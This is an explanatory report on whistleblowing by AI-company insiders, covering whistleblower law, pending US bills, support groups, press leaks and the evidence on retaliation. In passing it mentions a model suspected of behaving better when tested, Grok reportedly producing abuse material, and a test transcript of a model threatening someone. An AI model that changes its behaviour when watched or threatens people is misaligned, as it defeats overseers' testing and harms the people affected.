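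The office encrypts reports and restricts which of its staff can read them. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it has seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to decide whether the case falls within its powers, and three months (six in exceptional cases) to report back on any action. If Lena wrote a month before a launch, she would probably learn in time whether the office could take the case, but might not hear what it had done until long after the launch.

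The AI Office also runs a separate tool for complaints about AI systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that this tool does not accept anonymous submissions. An insider who wants to stay anonymous therefore cannot use it.

### Britain's health and safety rule

Britain has left the EU, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and American developers' London offices rely on British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if the employer has broken no law.

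This suits Lena better than California's general statute, but the word "likely" could be a problem for her. In *Kraus v Penta* (2003), which concerned another part of the same provision, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Lena may not think the model will probably hurt anyone. She could argue that releasing it would endanger people even if the chance of a disaster were small.

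A worker can fairly easily get protection for a report to the employer. Reports to officials get comparable protection only if they go to a body on a government list and concern a matter within that body's remit. Britain has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI. Lena could try the Health and Safety Executive, which is on the list and deals with dangers to the public from people's work, but its experience is mostly with physical hazards. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has more relevant expertise but is not a regulator.

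British law protects a disclosure to the press only if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true and is not acting for personal gain. The worker must usually also have raised the matter already or have good reason not to, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A London researcher who wrote to California's attorney general would probably have to meet similar conditions, because the British list of prescribed recipients is made up of British bodies.

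British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, and it sets no upper limit on compensation. But a dismissed employee must show that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. This standard is harder to meet than the American contributing-factor test, which requires only that the disclosure played some part. The law also excludes many people who are genuinely self-employed, probably including Ben.

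### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Chuck Grassley is its lead sponsor.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing threshold, so it would apply to almost any business that pays someone to work, not only to frontier AI developers. It protects reports on two subjects:

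- **An "AI security vulnerability"** is any security lapse that "could potentially" let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise.
- **An "AI violation"** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The first definition fits the memo in which Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that foreign agents could steal OpenAI's model weights. It less clearly covers his warning about training methods, because the bill defines the technology as an "artificial system", and a method is not obviously one.

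The second definition would help Nadia, the engineer with no safety duties. In the example of a lawful release that could help someone make a deadly virus, she, Lena and Ben would all have a good claim to protection if they told an official. Lena's suspicion about the tests is a harder case. Her manager considered her memo and disagreed, so the company could argue that it had responded appropriately. Lena would only have to show that she reasonably believed it had not.

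The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has the authority to act. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, so it would not have covered what Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI dismissed him. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members, and a court might have to decide whether an outside director "works for" the company.

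### Complaints, remedies and waivers

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill generally allows up to six years to sue, but it uses the Labor Department procedure from an aviation safety law, which requires a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation. Someone who relied on the six-year limit and waited a year could therefore miss the first step. The same procedure includes the contributing-factor test.

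A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Suppose Nadia loses a $300,000 salary and $1.5 million of unvested stock that would have vested evenly over three years, and she wins after two years. Her doubled salary would be $1.2 million, ignoring interest and anything she earned elsewhere. If the court also counted the $1 million of stock that would have vested by then as back pay, that would be doubled too, bringing the total to $3.2 million.

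The bill does not specify whether stock counts. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might treat the value of a private company's stock as speculative, and that the bill doesn't clearly forbid clawbacks. They propose adding a sentence that expressly defines an equity clawback as retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", and a former employee could use that provision to challenge exclusion from a tender offer.

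No contract or company policy could waive the rights in the bill, and a company could not make a worker go to arbitration before seeking relief. A release of existing retaliation claims, like OpenAI's, should therefore not affect claims under the bill, although courts might still allow a worker to settle a dispute.

The bill is less clear about trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and does not expressly permit disclosing trade secrets. Federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, so if an employee reported a danger that broke no law and included secret test results, the company might argue that the report was unlawful. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

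### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of this defence policy bill every year, so an amendment can become law without a separate vote on the subject. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, although the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

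It was still unclear in early December whether the amendment had survived. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, described the defence bill as almost done. Senators usually propose hundreds of amendments to this bill, and most never get a vote, so the proposal alone is weak evidence that the protections will become law. The separate Senate bill and its House counterpart were still pending when the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, described them.

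### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. Its whistleblower section would protect reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

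| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Certain safety staff | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic ones only | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| Back pay | Not specified | Double | Double |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required for large developers | Not required | Not required |

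Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the section a serious defect because state laws already protect employees who report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post on the draft's successor, calls it the draft's best-thought-out provision, citing its coverage of the whole industry and its ban on waivers. Bullock is right about the most important gap, since Nadia could not report a dangerous but lawful release. He adds that Trahan's office has indicated it might fix this. But he understates what contractors would gain. The draft would make it a violation of federal law for a company to break its own safety framework, so Ben could report it.

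The sponsors then dropped the whistleblower section and, on 23 July, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill has a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not forbid retaliation against employees who use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the omission. Obernolte also introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have meant to leave whistleblower protection to that bill.

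### Would federal law override SB 53's protections?

The draft Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", but also states that the draft would preserve general labour and workplace protections. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to every industry, so they would almost certainly remain in force.

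SB 53's employee protections are harder to classify because they are workplace rules that apply only to AI developers. The draft defines development as activities such as training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe to release. A ban on dismissing Lena for making a report doesn't regulate how the company does any of these things. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, and the ban should probably survive that test. The sponsors' promise to federalize SB 53 supports the opposite conclusion, and a company facing a lawsuit would certainly quote that promise.

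Whistleblower groups had already raised this fear about earlier proposals to override state AI laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they argued that an override would remove SB 53's protection for employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

The override in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower but has no end date. It stops states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The list does not include retaliation, and it covers disclosures made "by a developer", not by an employee. SB 53's ban on retaliation therefore looks fairly safe. Its requirement that companies send monthly updates to people who report anonymously is more vulnerable, since a company could argue that those updates are disclosures about how it manages risks.

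Either proposal would probably override SB 53's transparency rules, so employees could no longer report breaches of those rules. They could instead report breaches of the new federal rules, and section 1102.5 would protect them for doing so. Employees would lose more if a court also struck down SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, because section 1102.5 does not cover those warnings.

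### Paying AI whistleblowers

Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor the EU directive requires anyone to pay whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give people who report illegal exports of advanced chips a share of the resulting fines, as the SEC does for its whistleblowers.

That method works poorly for warnings about AI models. If a dangerous release breaks no law, there is no fine to share. Even if it does break a law, the fine may be too small for an award to cover the whistleblower's losses. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so an award of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, while Nadia expected to lose $955,000 by publishing a warning. The Great American AI Act draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so a 60-day violation could produce an award of $6 million to $18 million.

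A city scheme, such as the one proposed in New York City, could pay whistleblowers only from the penalties the city collects or from its own budget. A fixed payment for any warning that experts judge well founded would also reward reports of dangers that break no law, but someone would have to choose the experts and decide what a prevented disaster is worth. Awards tied to daily fines give an insider a reason to wait while the fines add up, unless delay can reduce the award, as it can at the SEC.

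### Objections to the federal bill

Sayidali and colleagues object that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act helps employees only after they have spoken out. The SEC, by contrast, can fine a company merely for imposing a contract that would silence people. It brought a record number of such cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI contracts would help employees who are still deciding whether to report.

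The bill also omits unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off after an unwelcome finding. The AI Whistleblower Initiative adds that the bill may not protect employees who report breaches of state AI law, or evaluators hired to test frontier models. A METR employee, for example, works for METR, so the bill's ban would not clearly stop OpenAI from retaliating against them.

Another objection is that the bill would protect too many reports. Its security provision covers lapses that "could potentially" help a thief, which could include almost any weak password, and its definition of AI covers far more than frontier models. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a minor flaw and then claim retaliation. The company would probably win if it had good records of the poor work, but it would still have to pay lawyers. Limiting the security provision to serious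 lapses would reduce this problem and still protect a warning like Aschenbrenner's.

Secrets could also leak through the officials who receive them. The bill protects a report to any member of Congress but doesn't require a secure channel, and the Constitution shields members who reveal information in a speech on the floor. But OnLabor prefers the bill to SB 53, arguing that it protects more people while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. Congress could lower the risk further by creating an encrypted channel like the AI Office's.

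Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) objects more broadly that lawmakers are relying on whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology. The bill would protect Lena's job if she reported a dangerous model, but would give the official who read her report no new power to stop the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would need to pass both bills for Lena to have a protected way to reach an official with that power.

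## Where can an insider take a concern outside the company, and what does leaking to the press risk?

Several non-profits help AI insiders decide whether to report a concern, and to whom. Most charge nothing, but none has any power over the companies. Other insiders go straight to a reporter and rely on anonymity for protection.

### Who offers what

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the group that campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies, specialises in AI but does not represent anyone legally. It puts technical questions to outside experts, and its *Contact Hub* directs people to organisations that give legal help.

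Whistleblower Aid represents clients for free, except for a small share of any SEC award. About half of its cases involve technology companies, according to AIWI's profile *Whistleblower Aid*. It takes only cases in which someone suspects law-breaking, which could rule out Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when it is being tested. The Government Accountability Project would suit her better, because its definition of whistleblowing includes reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It charges reduced fees, and waives them for clients who are out of work and have no money.

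The National Whistleblower Center, which helped Senator Grassley draft the federal AI bill, sends people to an affiliated fund that gives no legal advice itself but looks for a private lawyer to take their case. The center's *Find A Whistleblower Attorney* recommends that applicants also keep searching on their own, because matches are hard to make.

The Signals Network works closely with journalists and provides their sources with lawyers, therapy, online security and, if necessary, a safe house. Lawyers and media specialists founded Psst in 2024. It gives free legal advice to technology and government workers and stores their reports in encrypted form.

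Legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has a fund for AI safety whistleblowers, but it pays only legal costs in American cases. Psst and The Signals Network can also contribute to therapy, security and living expenses during a case.

| Organisation | Legal advice | Money | Help with the press | Stores reports |
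|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | Referrals only | Referrals only | No | No |
| Psst | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Signals Network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower Aid | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Government Accountability Project | Yes | Reduced fees | Yes | No |
| National Whistleblower Center | Referrals only | No | No | No |
| LASST | Yes | Legal costs only | No | No |

These groups are tiny compared with the companies. The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) lists budgeted revenue of $856,000 for the year to June 2026. The group set aside $105,000 of this for its protection programme, excluding staff costs, which is roughly $1,300 for each person it supported in 2025. None of these grants could replace the $1.5 million of unvested stock that Nadia, the engineer deciding whether to publish a warning, stands to lose.

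The Signals Network received 556 requests in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and supported 79 people, all but one of whom stayed anonymous. By about mid-2026 it had received over 350 more requests and could not respond to everyone, according to its *Awareness & More People Speaking Up*. These figures cover every industry, so they don't show how many AI insiders asked for help or were turned away.

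Some of the money comes from donors who worry about AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 it allotted up to $294,000 to Psst and about $1 million to LASST, including matching funds. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and an Anthropic employee might want to ask about that connection before seeking help. The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies' whistleblowing policies, helps fund The Signals Network.

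### Asking experts without naming the company

Before Lena risks anything, she may want to know whether her suspicion is serious. AIWI built its Third Opinion service for this purpose. Suppose she asks, "What evidence that a model behaves differently when it is being tested should make a developer delay its release?"

AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the steps:

1. Lena submits the question through Tor, software that hides a user's location. She receives a login code and has to keep checking for replies, because AIWI stores no email address for her.
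2. AIWI's staff talk to her on an anonymous call, with her camera off. They help her sharpen the question, remove identifying details and choose suitable experts.
3. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
4. AIWI passes their answers to Lena and relays any follow-up questions.
5. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The experts don't learn Lena's name or her employer's. AIWI doesn't need her name either, but it asks what type of organisation she works for so that it can choose experts with no ties to that organisation. By default, she doesn't learn who the experts are. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 lacked this anonymity because they had dealt with outside safety groups directly.

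The question itself could still reveal who she is. Few people study how models behave under test, and an expert might guess which company had the problem. AIWI advises people to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question, and to disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer. AIWI does not promise that it will find an expert, that the answer will be correct or that the person asking will stay completely anonymous.

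The experts can explain what would count as good evidence, but they can't examine her results because she has left out the confidential details, so she still has to judge whether her evidence is good enough. Their answers can also take several weeks, which is a long time if the launch is a month away.

### Waiting for a second report

Several employees may share a concern without knowing it, because nobody wants to speak first. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 records about Uber, waited many months for colleagues to come forward. The Psst Safe is meant to solve this problem by letting people deposit a report that stays unread until someone else deposits a similar one.

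A depositor can label a report with the company, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare these labels by hand. If two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss the legal options. Neither depositor learns the other's identity, or what the other wrote, without permission. People can also ask for a lawyer immediately, and Psst's *Safe* gives a target reply time of three business days.

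The system hides depositors from each other better than it hides them from Psst. Someone at Psst holds the key that decrypts the reports, and a company could sue to obtain it, as *Time* magazine pointed out when the Safe opened in January 2025. Harvard researchers have built a prototype that would reduce this risk by splitting each encrypted report into fragments and spreading them across independent servers, according to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived.

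Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* explains that the planned design would also check that a depositor works at the company. Without this check, a company's security team could deposit a fake complaint. If Psst then called to discuss a match, the company would learn that a real complaint existed, though not who had made it.

A store like this needs many users. Suppose ten of Lena's colleagues share her concern. If each has a 1% chance of depositing a report, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If each has a 5% chance, the figure rises to about 40%. According to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in the Safe, and had found at least one match. Most people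 who contacted Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away.

A match makes it harder for the company to single anyone out. In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil producers while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told Time that Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information. But two matching reports are not always independent evidence, since both people may have read the same mistaken memo. If Lena chose to wait for a match, her report would not delay the launch.

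### When a conversation is privileged

Lawyer-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they said in confidence when seeking or giving legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If Lena tells her lawyer about a test result, the company can't demand a record of the conversation, but a court could still require her to say what she knows about the result.

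The Tech Worker Handbook says that talking to a lawyer does not breach an NDA. Handing over documents is riskier, because the federal immunity for giving trade secrets to a lawyer applies only when someone is reporting a suspected violation of law. The Government Accountability Project doesn't accept documents with an application.

Attorney-client privilege can begin before a lawyer agrees to take the case. The Government Accountability Project and Whistleblower Aid, on its *SecureDrop* page, both tell applicants that privilege covers their messages even if the organisation turns them down. Whistleblower Aid accepts an anonymous first message but needs proof of identity before it can represent anyone. The Government Accountability Project has twice gone to federal court to defeat subpoenas for whistleblowers' names.

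Conversations with AIWI are not privileged, so a court could order it to hand over any records it still has. AIWI warns people not to describe their specific situation when they ask which organisation to approach. If Lena needs experts to examine confidential results, it is safer to hire a lawyer first and have the lawyer consult them, which can bring their advice under the privilege too. Psst asks depositors who want a lawyer to contact them to confirm that they are seeking legal advice, because that purpose makes the report privileged. A note stored for later, without asking anyone for advice, would have a weaker claim to privilege.

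People can also lose attorney-client privilege by including an outsider in the conversation. In February 2026, in United States v. Heppner, a federal judge in New York ruled that it did not cover an executive's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The executive, who was under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences and later gave them to his lawyers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Impact of Using GenAI on Maintaining Privilege* (2026). The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges were not confidential. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* notes that legal scholars disagree about whether this should be the rule.

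An employment lawyer interviewed for The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* said that more and more clients use AI tools to write even their first emails and case summaries. AI insiders have a further reason to avoid this, because an OpenAI employee who asks ChatGPT for help with a complaint about OpenAI is giving the text to OpenAI.

### What three leaks changed

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracks 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which unnamed people disclosed information about AI companies, and classes 16 as AI safety cases. The selection favours leaks that made news, so it can't show how often leaking works. *Anonymous Sources* also credits leaks with some later events that may have had other causes.

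The clearest success of a leak to the press involved Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document that set rules for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, revised it, and later overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries.

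This leak had several advantages. The source had a document, so Meta could not dismiss the story as a rumour. Anyone could understand what was wrong with the rules, and Meta could correct them by rewriting a few passages. The story also revealed nothing that would help a competitor build a better model.

A leak about OpenAI achieved less. In April 2025, eight people familiar with its safety testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for testing its most important models from months to days, and that it sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. METR, which evaluated models for OpenAI, supported their account. AIWI reports that the story led to questions from Congress, but does not mention any promise of longer tests. In 2026, OpenAI executives were still telling staff that tests had to be quick so that models could ship on time. Longer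 tests would have delayed products, which would have cost the company much more than rewriting a document.

xAI is the hardest of the three cases to assess. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former workers told Business Insider that they had seen users ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material, and that Grok had sometimes produced it. xAI had sent no reports to the American clearing house for such material in 2024. The following February, former employees gave internal documents to The Washington Post, and French police raided xAI's offices within days.

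AIWI presents the raid as a consequence of the leaks, but police rarely organise a raid in a few days, and the authorities had their own reasons to investigate after Grok caused a public scandal over sexual deepfakes in December 2025. The workers' accounts probably helped show that managers had received warnings, which outsiders could not have learned from Grok's output.

### What a leak can cost

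A company may identify an employee who leaks to the press. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly gave it news stories, and it searched for employees who could have seen the leaked information. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Meta dismissed about 20 people for sharing internal information with journalists.

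Sixty-seven newsrooms accept tips through SecureDrop, an anonymous submission system, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *2025 Impact Report*. SecureDrop can hide who sent a file, but the article may still give the source away by including a detail that only a few people knew. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 came under scrutiny during a search for an article's source, which they deny being.

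In the United States, someone who leaks to the press gives up most legal protection, so the company may dismiss them and sue for breach of the NDA. European Union and British law protect some disclosures to the press, but only under strict conditions.

Readers may misunderstand leaked material without its context. A transcript in which a model threatens someone looks alarming, but testers may have spent days trying to provoke that behaviour. A named source can explain this, but a journalist may be unable to question an anonymous one. Sandrine Rigaud, an investigative editor quoted by GIJN, warns that AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce, so reporters have to spend longer checking documents.

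Finally, a leak can expose secrets that companies have good reasons to keep. Reporters can leave out dangerous details, and they could tell the Meta story without any. But a reporter may not recognise that a passage about a model's weaknesses would help a criminal, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. The risk is greatest when a source hands over a large collection of files without reading them all.

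### How the options compare

| | Speed | Protection | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to the press | Days to months, depending on how much the reporter must check | Mostly anonymity | Strong if the fault is easy to understand and cheap to fix |
| Report to a regulator | Up to three months for an answer from the EU's AI Office, or six in exceptional cases; often years at the SEC | Legal protection, if the report qualifies | Fines or orders, but only within the regulator's powers |
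| Support group | Days for a first reply, often weeks for expert answers | Privilege, if a lawyer is involved | None directly; can improve a report or stop a mistaken one |

An insider can use more than one of these options, and the order matters. If they have not yet contacted a reporter, a lawyer can help them file a protected report, perhaps anonymously, and advise them on what to say to the press if officials do nothing. Someone who leaks first can still file a report afterwards, but a court may treat the leak as a lawful reason for dismissal.

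This advice is least satisfying for someone like Nadia. Suppose her company in California releases a dangerous model without breaking any law. SB 53 would protect safety staff who told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but Nadia has no safety duties. Whistleblower law would therefore protect her no more for telling the attorney general than for telling Reuters. She still has reason to speak to a lawyer first. AIWI argues that insiders often have more protection than they realise, and a lawyer who compares her test results with the company's public statements may find a violation she missed.

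## How common is retaliation, and how far does fear of it keep AI staff silent?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often AI developers punish staff who raise safety concerns. Studies of other fields suggest that roughly a third to two-thirds of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, depending on whom the researchers count. The evidence on how many AI employees stay silent out of fear is even weaker.

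### Punishment that leaves little trace

Dismissal is the easiest form of retaliation to see. An AI insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched AIWI's campaign for public reporting policies, expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

Lena's manager could leave her off the team for the next model, stop inviting her to launch meetings or give her less computing power for her safety tests. Each decision has an ordinary business explanation. A year later she would have little to show for her time, which would justify a poor review and a smaller stock grant. A round of layoffs can also hide retaliation, because the company is choosing many people at once.

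Retaliation can continue after someone leaves. A former manager can give a poor reference in a private message to a friend at another company, and rejected applicants rarely learn why. Winning in court may not repair the damage. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but still has no job, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*

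Foreign staff who are fired may also lose their right to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Because employees already know this rule, they can be afraid to speak up even if their employer never threatens them.

Answering a legal threat costs much more than making one. Koch told Transformer that an AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). AIWI also reports that OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit critics. Neither action targeted an employee, but employees who heard about these cases might expect similar treatment.

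### Why a small field raises the cost

Few companies train frontier models, and researchers frequently move between them. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense also left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. A manager at one developer therefore often has former colleagues at the others.

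Suppose Nadia, the engineer deciding whether to publish a warning, could work for five other developers, each with a 50% chance of rejecting her as a troublemaker. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If all five rely on the same rumour, that chance could be as high as 50%. An accountant with 200 possible employers has much less to fear from one hostile former boss.

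Nadia's specialised skills would be worth less in another field. Even an outside evaluator might hesitate to hire her if its work depended on access to her former employer's models. But competition for staff protects people with rare skills, such as Leike.

### What general surveys find

The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears appeals from American federal employees, surveyed federal staff about whistleblowing in 1992 and 2010. In both surveys, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. Such surveys include people whose reports never made the news, so they are a better guide to ordinary cases than lists of famous whistleblowers. But federal employees have stronger job security than at-will staff at an AI company.

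In the private sector, the accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 board members, managers and other staff in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Of those who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54% said they had faced pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). EY gave no further details, so the pressure could range from a colleague's advice to a manager's threat. The figure also describes attempts to prevent a report rather than retaliation for making one.

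Court records give much lower figures than surveys because few people who suffer retaliation ever get a judgment. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, and 300 say in an anonymous survey that their employer punished them. Most of them lost a project or a promotion and decide a lawsuit isn't worth the expense. Thirty sue, 24 of them settle, and two of the remaining six win. The retaliation rate among those who reported is then 30% based on the survey, but only 0.2% based on court judgments.

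Both methods produce errors. Some survey respondents will blame retaliation for missing a promotion they wouldn't have received anyway. Courts can reject a genuine claim because the employee can't prove the employer's reason, and they never see disputes that go to private arbitration. The survey figure is probably closer to the truth, since most of the 300 never put their claims before a judge.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

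*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most detailed recent study written with AI in mind. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields on the person, the organisation and the outcome, which typically took 90 to 180 minutes.

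Many results are ranges because some information was missing. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| Outcome | Share of the sample | People out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |
| Death threats | 13–23% | 4–7 |
| Harm to career | 43–57% | 13–17 |
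| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% | 5–9 |

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. Ten also seemed to have a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. This suggests that many people go outside only after an internal report fails.

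Retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 cases, loss of social standing in at least 14, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 12. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to lose a lot of social standing because the industry is relatively tight-knit. But all 30 people in the study came forward anyway, so it can't show how many others these deterrents kept silent.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and favours successful, famous cases. This could make retaliation look more or less common than it is, as with the publicly known AI cases. Beri and Baker note that other studies also found moral motives and a gradual move towards outside reporting, but neither finding helps confirm the retaliation rate.

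Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, a standard margin of error would widen the range from 57–67% to roughly 39–81%. The cases also differ from those in AI. Government bodies account for 43% of them, and intelligence is the most common industry, at 20%. Someone who leaks intelligence secrets may go to prison, whereas an AI employee who breaks an NDA usually risks a lawsuit.

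Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies:

- **Money:** pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law.
- **Safety:** ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- **Secrecy:** accept anonymous reports, and secure the office's systems against intruders.
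- **Capacity:** hire enough staff to process reports well.
- **Trust:** publicise the office through press releases and compulsory training, get officials and industry leaders to endorse it, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Beri and Baker also suggest special visas for whistleblowers abroad. Their case for protection draws directly on the sample, but their case for rewards and anonymity rests mostly on other research and general reasoning. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, and only four sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute the low number seeking anonymity partly to their reliance on famous cases and partly to stress. They cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

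### What AI staff say about speaking up

In October 2026 a survey by Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

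The 82% is weak evidence of silence about dangerous models. Someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy would count towards it, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than staff at frontier AI developers. The reasons respondents gave are more informative, since they mentioned future employers about as often as stock.

AIWI's interviews are relevant because they focus on AI companies. Many of the current and former insiders it spoke to did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. But AIWI campaigns for better reporting systems, and the people who agree to talk to it may be more worried than most staff.

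The AI WhistleblowerInitiative (AIWI) and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, which channels they know of and how their company evaluates reports. AIWI screens out impostors with trivial questions about the industry. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey may not show whether fear is worse at one company than another.

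AI staff also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research that attributes engineers' failure to act on risks they recognise to workplace culture. An employee may also stay silent because they expect managers to ignore a warning.

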